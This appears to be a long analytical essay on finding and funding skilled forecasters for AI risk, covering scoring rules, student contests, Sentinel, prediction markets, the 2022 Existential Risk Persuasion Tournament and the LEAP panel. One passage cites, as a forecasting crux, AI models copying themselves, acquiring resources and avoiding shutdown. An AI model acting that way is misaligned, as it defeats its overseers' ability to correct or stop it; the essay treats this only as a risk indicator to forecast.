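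Teams would estimate the probability of a disaster with and without a policy, assuming the government adopts it immediately. The difference is the policy's "absolute risk mitigation". Suppose one policy costs $1 million and cuts the risk by one percentage point, another costs $100 million and cuts it by two, and a third costs $1 billion and cuts it by five. The first cuts the risk most per dollar, but a government with $100 million to spend on one policy should choose the second. Nobody can fully check these estimates, because each policy is either adopted or not.

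The scheme also scores very small probabilities differently. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, their Brier scores barely differ even if the disaster happens (1.96 and 2.00). Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, for which higher is better. The two forecasters would then score −4.6 and −6.9. But if the disaster doesn't happen, they score −0.010 and −0.001, so organisers would still need hundreds of questions to tell which forecaster was right.

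Different tasks might reveal different kinds of talent. The researchers expected superforecasters to be better at prediction and specialists to be better at building trees of warning signs. They suggested awarding titles such as "super-question-generator" and "super-persuader". They also wanted to train entrants in simulated worlds and in games like Battleship, where an organiser can compare a player's questions with the best possible ones.

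The paper gives an example of how much these methods might help. A threat has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. A policy chosen by one trusted expert reduces that to 8%, while a policy produced by the full set of contests reduces it to 5.7%. The researchers call these figures guesswork, and the figures should carry little weight. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried some of the ideas, including reciprocal scoring and contests in persuasion, although its superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about AI.

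### Student contests and job offers

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a competition for project ideas. One entry, *Prestigious forecasting tournaments for students*, proposed a contest as prestigious as the Mathematical Olympiad, in which students would forecast the answers to important questions. Universities might give course credit for taking part. Winners would get an impressive CV entry and a fast-tracked application to organisations that employ superforecasters. The fund did pay for some forecasting, including a Metaculus project that asked for predictions up to 100 years ahead (*Metaculus Launches the Forecasting Our World In Data Project*). The fund closed after FTX collapsed that November.

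Others have since run smaller student contests. *OPTIC Announcing Intercollegiate Forecasting Tournaments* describes in-person events funded by Open Philanthropy and sponsored by Metaculus and the trading firm SIG. Metaculus and the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, launched a contest for American students in October 2025, and Good Judgment ran a university challenge the same autumn.

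| Contest | Test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIC | Teams of 3 to 5 answer about 30 questions in a couple of hours | Awards a few months later, when the questions have resolved |
| RAND and Metaculus | 21 policy questions | $10,000 in prizes and a year among RAND's Pro Forecasters |
| Good Judgment | At least 12 questions | Personal feedback reports for some of the top ten |

The RAND contest comes closest to the 2022 idea, because it leads to paid work on policy. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, the program's forecasters spend 8 to 10 hours a month forecasting and explaining their reasoning, to improve the analysis behind US policy decisions. Most qualify through past accuracy on RAND's site. A few get in through an open call, where applicants submit evidence such as a top-50 ranking on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, according to RAND Forecasting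 Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*.

None of these contests has enough questions to measure an individual's skill reliably. If scores vary as much as in the earlier illustration, 21 questions can separate two people only when their average Brier scores differ by at least about 0.13, which is most of the gap between superforecasters and trained people who worked alone. The contest's topics, which RAND says included North Korean nuclear tests and coups in Africa, also did little to show who understands AI. The year as a Pro may be more valuable than the contest, because it gives the winners time to build a substantial track record.

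Bridgewater Associates, one of the largest hedge funds, has the clearest link between contests and jobs. Its first contest with Metaculus, in 2024, had an open track and an undergraduate track. Metaculus' *Bridgewater Forecasting Contest 2024* reports that the same person won both, and that Bridgewater was reviewing entrants' results alongside their résumés. Bridgewater's flyer for the next contest, *Get in the Game*, reports that several competitors chose to interview and received internship offers. The 2026 contest ran from January to March with $30,000 in prizes. Metaculus' announcement of it, *Bridgewater Contest*, said that top forecasters in the previous contest had received "multiple offers". Entrants must still pass interviews to be hired, so Bridgewater uses the scores to choose which candidates to consider.

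Bridgewater also runs a challenge called *Submit Your Forecast* with Global Citizen, a campaign group. Entrants submit at least ten yes/no forecasts about AI or governments' growing control of trade, over one to five years, with an essay that ties them together. The best entrants defend their forecasts at a live debate, and five win $25,000 each and may be considered for a job. One earlier winner, Nick Hamilton, became an investment associate at the firm. Entries closed in August 2026, and Bridgewater planned to announce the winners soon after the debate, before most of the forecasts could resolve, so it is choosing people mainly for how well they reason and argue. An organisation working on AI risk could use this method to recruit forecasters without waiting years for outcomes, but it may favour good debaters over good forecasters.

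Employers other than hedge funds also want good forecasters. An advert on the job site Handshake sought superforecasters to help develop AI forecasting models and judge the models' forecasts against human ones. It named the Good Judgment Project, RAND's programme and the Swift Centre, a British organisation that employs forecasters with strong records to advise decision-makers. A charity that pays to find forecasters may end up finding them for employers that can pay them more.

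### Professional forecasters and Sentinel

Metaculus' Pro Forecasters can already be hired to work on catastrophic risks. Metaculus helps each client turn what it needs to know into precise questions for a selected team. For the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Pros forecast respiratory diseases, updated their forecasts as bird flu and measles spread, and contributed to monthly reports. Metaculus lists AI among the subjects of several Pros, including Peter Wildeford. But clients choose the questions, so the Pros work on catastrophic risks only when a client pays for that work.

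Samotsvety is a small forecasting team founded by Nuño Sempere. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) quotes Scott Alexander as saying that the team won the CSET Foretell tournament with a relative Brier score around twice as good as the next-best team's. Sempere and Sur use this record to raise money for Sentinel, which they founded to watch for global catastrophes. Sentinel's design is close to Zhang's centre combined with a crisis unit, and the memo refers readers to Zhang's post.

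By August 2024, Sentinel had a foresight team of four, all from Samotsvety, and about ten people in an emergency reserve. The team used language models to sift about two million news items a week, discussed the most worrying ones and published its forecasts. If a danger grew serious enough, the team would alert the reserve, whose members had backgrounds in biosecurity, software and other fields. They might warn officials, build websites or gather data. Sempere and Sur took inspiration from VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic to find out which ones had vaccines, and produced better information than the government.

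The founders imagine a first large campaign of AI persuasion. In their scenario, the foresight team notices small trials. The reserve then tries to trace who is behind them, pays engineers to build a tool that detects the messages, and collects examples of the arguments from people who received them. This is much more concrete than the AI part of Zhang's proposal. It is unclear whether a dozen part-time volunteers could do this in time, and the founders themselves called the response team unproven.

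Sentinel's smallest proposed annual budget was about $346,000, split equally between foresight and emergency response. Funders were more interested in foresight. In a later appeal, *Forecasting global disasters*, Sempere wrote that Sentinel had concentrated on foresight and automated tools because of what funders wanted. The appeal had raised $50,705 towards a goal of $1.5 million. So Sentinel gave less priority to emergency response, the part of the plan that would have acted on its warnings, even though Sempere and Zhang think that people who saw past crises coming often failed to act.

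Sentinel's weekly reports mostly cover events that will resolve within months. In one issue from mid-2026, Sentinel gave a 53% chance (range 21% to 70%) that a new ceasefire between the United States and Iran would take effect before September. It also forecast whether the US president would issue an order on the security of open-source AI models before 2027. Readers can check forecasts like these, which is an advantage over a private centre. Sentinel's successes include anticipating that the World Health Organization would declare mpox an international emergency. It hasn't yet had to warn of a catastrophe on the scale it was built for.

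### A hundred markets on AI

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (Sempere, April 2026) proposes turning forecasters' attention to AI on a much larger scale. Sempere estimates that the forecasting community has between 5,000 and 100,000 people, depending on whom one counts. The main proposal is to create 100 questions about AI on Polymarket and provide each with $1 million of liquidity (money available for others to trade against). Anyone could enter, and forecasters would be selected by their trading profits. The markets would also produce public probabilities, which people could compare with the claims of pundits who dismiss or exaggerate AI progress.

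Suppose a sponsor uses Hanson's automated market for a yes/no question that starts at 50%, and is willing to lose at most $1 million. A trader who correctly realises that the chance is 60%, and moves the price to match, can expect to make about $29,000. One who correctly moves it to 90% can expect about $531,000. The sums would differ on Polymarket, which uses an order book, but rewards of this size could pay for weeks of serious research and would also attract skilled traders who currently bet on sport.

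Sempere wants conditional funding to turn the forecasts into action. A donor might promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, or release money in stages before any such attack, as a trusted forecast of its probability reaches 5%, 50% and 75%. Donors could make such promises even about threats they consider unlikely, since they would pay only if they were wrong about the threat.

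A trigger like this would tempt people to manipulate the price. If the price in the same automated market had fallen to 3%, pushing it up to 5% would cost only about $30,000, which is little to someone who hopes to receive part of the $100 million. Other traders could profit by pushing it back down, so a donor should at least require the price to stay above the threshold for some time.

Sempere doubts that the 100 markets are the most efficient way to spend $100 million, and would rather give smaller amounts to selected forecasting organisations. The argument for markets is that they are easy to scale up. But using them to find talent would have all the problems of ranking people by profit, and employees of AI companies would already know some of the answers.

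A reader of Sempere's proposal objects that nobody can collect winnings if everyone is dead. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner either way, so its price should be close to zero even if all the traders expect extinction. The reader points out that asking about a smaller catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves markets working, and an 85% chance of neither. The true chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is 15%, but traders care only about the futures in which they can spend their winnings, so they will price a contract on that loss at about 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%.

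Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist pays the pessimist now and the pessimist repays more later if the world survives. But this is a loan, so its terms depend on interest rates and trust as well as on beliefs about extinction. Tournaments don't need anyone to collect winnings, so forecasters have less reason to distort their answers. Still, nobody would be left to score the people who had correctly predicted extinction. Both markets and tournaments work better on earlier events, such as whether an AI-enabled attack causes $1 billion in damage, and people can build a track record by forecasting those events.

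*Choosing forecasters who agree.* Sempere also warns that people could use forecasts "essentially as propaganda", by asking leading questions, picking sympathetic forecasters and collecting probabilities from people with nothing at stake. This could easily happen under one of Zhang's suggestions, which was to publicise superforecasters' estimates of existential risk to persuade students and officials to take it seriously, as long as the estimates were "not-crazy" by the movement's own standards. If a group publishes only the estimates it finds reasonable, those estimates will reflect what it already believed.

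Selecting people by track record doesn't prevent an organiser from choosing a panel that will give a particular answer. Suppose 100 people have equally good records on short-range questions, but half of them think the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is around 1% and the other half think it is around 20%. An organiser who wants a panel of 20 can get either answer by choosing everyone from one half, and can truthfully say that every member is an excellent forecaster.

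People might also exaggerate the danger on purpose, and some argue that the scoring should penalise underestimates more heavily because they are the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reject this because they want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be. To discourage exaggeration, Sempere prefers making forecasters stake money on their answers, which could work for cyberattacks but can't for extinction. For extinction, an organiser has to rely on procedure instead, by announcing the questions and the rule for choosing forecasters before seeing anyone's answers, including people known to disagree, and publishing the result whatever it is.

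## How well have proven forecasters judged AI?

Hiring people with good forecasting records to work on AI makes sense only if their skill carries over to AI. The main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, whose shorter-range questions have begun to resolve. The superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the subject experts, but they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. They also estimated the risk from AI as much lower, and their accuracy so far is very weak evidence of whether those estimates are right.

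### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who had earned that title by forecasting short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's summary of the AI forecasts, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers may be reversed, since the summary gives the median forecast of 88 superforecasters on AI risk.

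*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. People first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

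The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause such an event.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
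| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. There were only about 30 AI experts, so their medians are less certain. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and least about nuclear war.

However, when Hadshar and colleagues asked how to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, so they seem to have judged that AI was getting too little attention for the size of its risk.

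The smallest figures in the table need particular caution. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that in a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that this probably affected the tournament much less, since experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it was the employee's opinion and not a test result.

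### Why months of argument changed few minds

The institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Few changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money on offer.

Several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for teammates' comments, by which time the details had faded. This person also found other people's notes hasty and hard to read, and felt no connection with "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements in depth. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made everyone more stubborn.

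Another problem is that about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement often worry about extinction. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more worried than experts in general, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect that worry rather than the difference between expertise and forecasting skill.

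The institute then tried a smaller project with much more discussion, which its research director, Ezra Karger, described in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The project brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged.

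The researchers also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap. One crux was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected the question to move their estimate by about 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 percentage points.

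The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the population and a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30%, but mostly expected the danger to come later.

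A survey after the XPT showed a similar pattern. It asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts gave 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate was six times as high for 2100, but only a little over twice as high for 2200. For a government deciding what to do in the next ten years, though, timing matters most.

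### What had happened by mid-2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI on four well-known tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

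| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they also thought the gold medal was unlikely. If the medal is scored as a yes/no question, a forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 1.67 and a forecast of 2.3% gets 1.91. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.50.

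Overall, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. The superforecasters caught up on climate technology, where both groups had been too optimistic but the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

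The superforecasters were more cautious about new technology in both fields, which hurt their accuracy on AI but helped it on climate. The overall tie partly reflects which questions happened to resolve first. A recruiter who wants AI forecasts should give more weight to the AI results than to the average, although there are very few of them.

The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and the ratios for MMLU, MATH and QuALITY were 3.5, 2.3 and 2.2. These results are closer to one surprise than to four, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than people expected. A single result favours the experts' view of AI by odds of only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying all four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

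Neither group scored well overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions favored the algorithms because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

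Still, the participants did better than educated members of the public, a sample of whom scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is about the gap between the middle of a class and the bottom 3%.

### Did the superforecasters choose the wrong comparisons?

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already seen a similar pattern on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that he tracked forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, recruited through the company Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. Hypermind is separate from the Good Judgment Project, so "superforecaster" may mean something looser here. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, after those of machine learning researchers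 had improved. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated, which suggests that some amateurs could judge AI progress well.

The harshest criticism came in a 2026 comment on Marcus Abramovitch's essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The commenter asked what had gone so wrong with Open Philanthropy's attempt to pay superforecasters for AI forecasts. Judging by its contents, the comment appears to be by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It compares the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast with those of "myself or Paul", and Yudkowsky had publicly compared forecasts on that question with the researcher Paul Christiano.

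Someone replied that the superforecasters had mostly been using reference classes (another name for comparison classes), and that people have always been bad at choosing one for AGI. The first commenter agreed and also criticized the choice of forecasters, saying the people hired had somehow ended up being those "without any inside view of AI". An inside view is a detailed understanding of how something works, as opposed to a record of how often it has happened.

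An example shows how much depends on the choice. A standard rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, covers cases where nothing is known except that an event has failed to happen for n years. The chance that it happens in the next k years is:

k / (n + k + 1)

The rule gives a forecaster in 2022 very different chances of an AI gold medal within three years, depending on when she starts counting. If she starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, there are 66 years without a medal and the chance is 3/70, or about 4%. If she thinks large language models are a new kind of system and starts in 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, there are two years without a medal and the chance is 3/6, or 50%. She needs to know something about language models to decide whether the earlier decades are relevant, and the critic thinks the superforecasters lacked that knowledge.

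The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters to start with comparison classes, which makes sense for coups and elections because there are many past cases to count. Forecasters who learned this habit may have relied on it too heavily when forecasting AI.

The forecasters did know something about the subject, though. According to Hadshar, XPT teams discussed whether larger models would keep improving as predictably as before, whether AI could improve itself, and whether safety research was keeping up. Some did cite the poor record of past forecasts of advanced AI, a reference-class argument for expecting slow progress. Others pointed out that recent progress had beaten predictions. It is hard to tell from a list of arguments how much weight each person gave them.

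An inside view isn't enough by itself either. The experts presumably knew more about AI, yet they gave the gold medal only an 8.6% chance. Another commenter noted that investors, who had a great deal of money at stake, had not thought Nvidia or OpenAI especially valuable before 2022. The comparison shows that the mistake was common, but it doesn't make the superforecasters' forecast any better.

AI has also sometimes moved more slowly than people expected. A forecaster who follows Metaculus closely wrote in the same thread that when their own AI forecasts are wrong, it is more often because progress was a bit slower than they predicted. They also reported that Metaculus has chosen Pro Forecasters for AI questions who are "much more bullish" than most superforecasters, including some who work in AI. For example, the Pros expected AI to have a far more dramatic effect on jobs than the Forecasting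 Research Institute's panel did. The commenter admitted that the two groups had not answered the same questions, and some of the evidence came from private projects.

If the report is accurate, the failure in the XPT was partly due to who was recruited, and not to forecasting skill in general. An organisation can find people with both a strong record and detailed knowledge of AI. But it should test them on AI questions before trusting them, because someone who expects fast progress will look skilled in a year when progress is fast, whether or not their reasons are good.

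Even specialists have reversed the direction of their AGI forecasts more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* found that almost everyone it followed who revised their forecast in 2025 chose a later date, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one.

### Looking for people who are good at AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, accepts much of the criticism. In a reply to Abramovitch, he wrote that he had been "underwhelmed" by typical experts and superforecasters on questions about AI capabilities, because they often underestimate progress. He thinks documenting this is useful, but identifying experts whom people should trust would be much more helpful.

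The institute's main attempt to do so is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025 and is due to run for three years. It regularly asks computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters for forecasts, and compares them with the public's. The questions have covered scientific discovery, jobs and the use of AI in AI research, among many other subjects. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can build a track record on AI for each of them, which is a better basis for choosing AI forecasters than a record on geopolitics.

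The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts gave broadly similar answers in the first three months. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Both groups expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies predicted.

The panel still expected large advances. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 6% a year, so a success within the first year or two would be a surprise. But one event couldn't show that the panel was badly calibrated.

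Superforecasters may have been slow to foresee AI's progress even in forecasting. In a February 2026 survey, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the published summary had left out important qualifications. By July, the institute had announced that AI systems were probably level with skilled humans on the benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Because the 2028 forecast was about beating superforecasters rather than matching them, it may not have missed by much.

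Readers can also misread a panel's numbers. The first LEAP results included a figure of 23% for "rapid progress". This was the panellists' prediction of how many of their fellow panellists would choose that description, but many people took it as the chance that AI would advance rapidly. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but thought 23% of colleagues would call it rapid, would have answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem.

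In April 2026, Rosenberg wrote that the institute was using the panel to identify "top AI forecasters" and hoped to publish an update soon. He also admitted that few of the panel's experts predict the kind of transformation that AI company leaders describe. If those leaders turn out to be right, the institute could end up choosing the best of a group that mostly shares the same mistaken view, so it plans to recruit more experts who expect such a transformation.

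A cheaper survey runs every year. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of people forecast the following year's AI benchmark results, AI companies' revenue and other indicators. One organiser explained in the comments on Abramovitch's essay that the survey is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and who forecasts it best. It wasn't designed to produce forecasts that decision-makers could use directly.

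Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the first year's forecasts. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on the benchmarks, but the organiser noted that they were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later. On at least one benchmark, forecasters expected a higher score than any single model achieved. Epoch AI did not read much into this, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

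Ryan G and Ajeya Cotra came second and third, which some people took as a reason to listen to them. The organiser already valued their views for other reasons, but warned against reading too much into so few questions. When a handful of benchmark questions all depend on the same trend, anyone who guessed the trend can end up near the top. Telling skill from luck would take several years of good results from the same people, preferably including a year when AI progress falls short of expectations.

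The 2026 survey can't yet provide that test because its questions run to the end of the year. The organiser spent 18 hours setting it up and others contributed perhaps 20 to 60 hours, but the organiser still called the decision to run it borderline. That judgement seems too modest, given how little direct evidence exists about who is good at forecasting AI. Repeating the survey for five years would take very little work compared with a large tournament.

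### Does the skill carry over?

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, remarks in passing that superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to others. How well this ability transfers to AI probably differs between questions about what AI systems can do, how they will affect society, and whether they will cause a disaster.

A good record on geopolitics looks like a weak guide to how well someone will forecast AI capabilities. In the XPT, superforecasters did worse than experts on all four AI tests, and Steinhardt's results suggest the same. General forecasting habits probably still help, because the tournament's participants as a whole did far better than the public, but that comparison covers all 38 questions and doesn't show how large the advantage was on AI alone. A recruiter looking for someone to predict next year's models should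 start with candidates' records on AI questions and treat superforecaster status as a bonus. This is practical because benchmarks resolve quickly.

**Social effects.** There is less evidence about how AI will change jobs, businesses and governments, but more reason to expect superforecasters' skill to carry over. Questions such as whether a parliament will pass an AI law by December resemble those on which they proved themselves. Adoption also depends on costs, habits and regulation, which tend to slow the spread of new technology. The climate results slightly favour the superforecasters, who were less optimistic than the experts about technologies that proved hard to build at scale.

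However, AI may spread faster than hydrogen plants. AI companies' revenue grew faster than respondents to the 2025 survey had predicted. This goes against the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores but overestimate real-world effects, though the survey's organiser called it a single, narrow data point. Rosenberg cites studies of how much AI helps people with a task as an exception to forecasters' usual underestimation. He thinks the evidence on adoption and social effects is still unclear.

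Economists disagree with some AI researchers about how much AI will change the economy in the next few years, and governments mostly listen to the economists. LEAP records both groups' forecasts, so it should eventually show which group deserved more attention. The XPT also has questions on the share of people in work in rich countries and on software's share of the US economy, but these don't resolve until 2030.

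No evidence shows that skill on short-term questions carries over to estimates of extinction risk. When the institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean clearly towards high or low estimates. These results therefore don't show whether the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is more or less credible than the AI experts' 3%.

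The study could have missed a modest link, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that accuracy on them is as reliable as a season in the Good Judgment Project's prediction polls, where the correlation between seasons was 0.38. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low risk estimates would then show up as only:

0.3 × √0.38 ≈ 0.18

With 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction, so a result of this size would be hard to distinguish from no correlation.

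The XPT participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risks, which also seems to favour the lower estimates. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that group had only five experts. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better than experts at predicting experts. The superforecasters may have known each other's views, since their small community has discussed forecasts for years.

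Some evidence also supports higher estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the XPT announcement noted that some of the best performers in Astral Codex Ten's contests, including the Samotsvety team and possibly Peter Wildeford, think AI is more dangerous than the average superforecaster does. The commenter acknowledged that this was a tiny sample and that these forecasters belong to the same social circles. The forecasters also became known through a blog whose readers often worry about AI.

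The questions that resolve in 2030 will be a somewhat better test, because they will show whether people who forecast well eight years ahead hold different views about the end of the century. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

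## Has finding forecasters been worth the money?

Donors in the effective altruism movement have spent perhaps $100 million on forecasting, mostly because they wanted research, platforms and useful probabilities. Whether they spent the money well depends mainly on whether the forecasts improved any decisions, and there is little public evidence that they did. The recruits were a by-product, and forecasting looks like a very expensive way to find them. One prominent critic thinks that only 5 to 25 previously unknown people have got jobs because they forecast well.

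### The case for cutting off the money

Marcus Abramovitch wants effective altruists to stop funding forecasting, though he points out in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (April 2026) that he would gain status if people thought it was useful. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and was still eighth more than two years after he stopped. He has also made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket.

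He argues that forecasting, like cryptocurrency, is a tool in search of a problem, and that its supporters should start with a particular bad decision and ask what would fix it, instead of asking how forecasting could improve decisions. One commenter replied that useful technologies, such as light bulbs and steam engines, often fail for decades before they succeed. That is true, but it would justify funding almost any invention, and the commenter accepted that effective altruists might reasonably stop funding forecasting.

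Abramovitch's main complaint is that he can't point to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about anything effective altruists care about. He estimates the movement's spending on forecasting at close to $100 million in the essay and about $125 million in a later comment, though he had not yet added up the grants. For comparison, he says that other donations have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and that one malaria charity has saved about 200,000 lives.

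Donors sometimes defend speculative grants as "hits-based giving", in which most bets fail and a few succeed enormously. Abramovitch replies that this only works if donors stop funding the bets that fail. An invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose a new field costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of producing $2 billion in benefits. The expected benefit is $200 million, so the bet is a good one. Suppose also that a field which was going to succeed would have had an 80% chance of producing clear results by now. If there are none, the chance of success falls to:

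(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

Another $100 million would then buy an expected benefit of only about $43 million. But if a successful field would have had only a 30% chance of producing clear results by now, the chance of success is still about 7%, and the expected benefit is about $144 million. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute says serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers began only in the last few years. If so, it is too early to give up on them, although that doesn't justify what donors spent before those efforts began.

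Abramovitch also thinks forecasting feels useful because it is fun. Someone who moves a price from 57% to 53% gets to be right when others are wrong, and can believe she has improved public knowledge. He compares this to playing board games, which he enjoys without claiming that it helps the world. He estimates that effective altruists and their friends have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting. Enjoyment could explain why people overrate forecasting, but plenty of enjoyable activities are useful, so his argument about results matters more.

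### Did forecasting find people who would otherwise have been missed?

One commenter replied to Abramovitch that forecasting is a way to find and screen able people. Joel Becker, another former number one on Manifold, joined the AI evaluator METR and worked on its well-known studies of how much AI helps people do their jobs. Eli Lifland later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Peter Wildeford started Rethink Priorities and now helps lead the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The commenter added that when donors have plenty of money, the hard part is finding good people and agreeing on who they are. Abramovitch accepts that forecasting is an "ok way to find talent" but says it hasn't found many people.

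A sceptic in the same discussion asked whether anyone had given these people opportunities because of their forecasting, and guessed that the pattern was "just positive selection". Able people tend to do well both at forecasting and in their careers, so they would appear on a list like this even if forecasting had never helped them.

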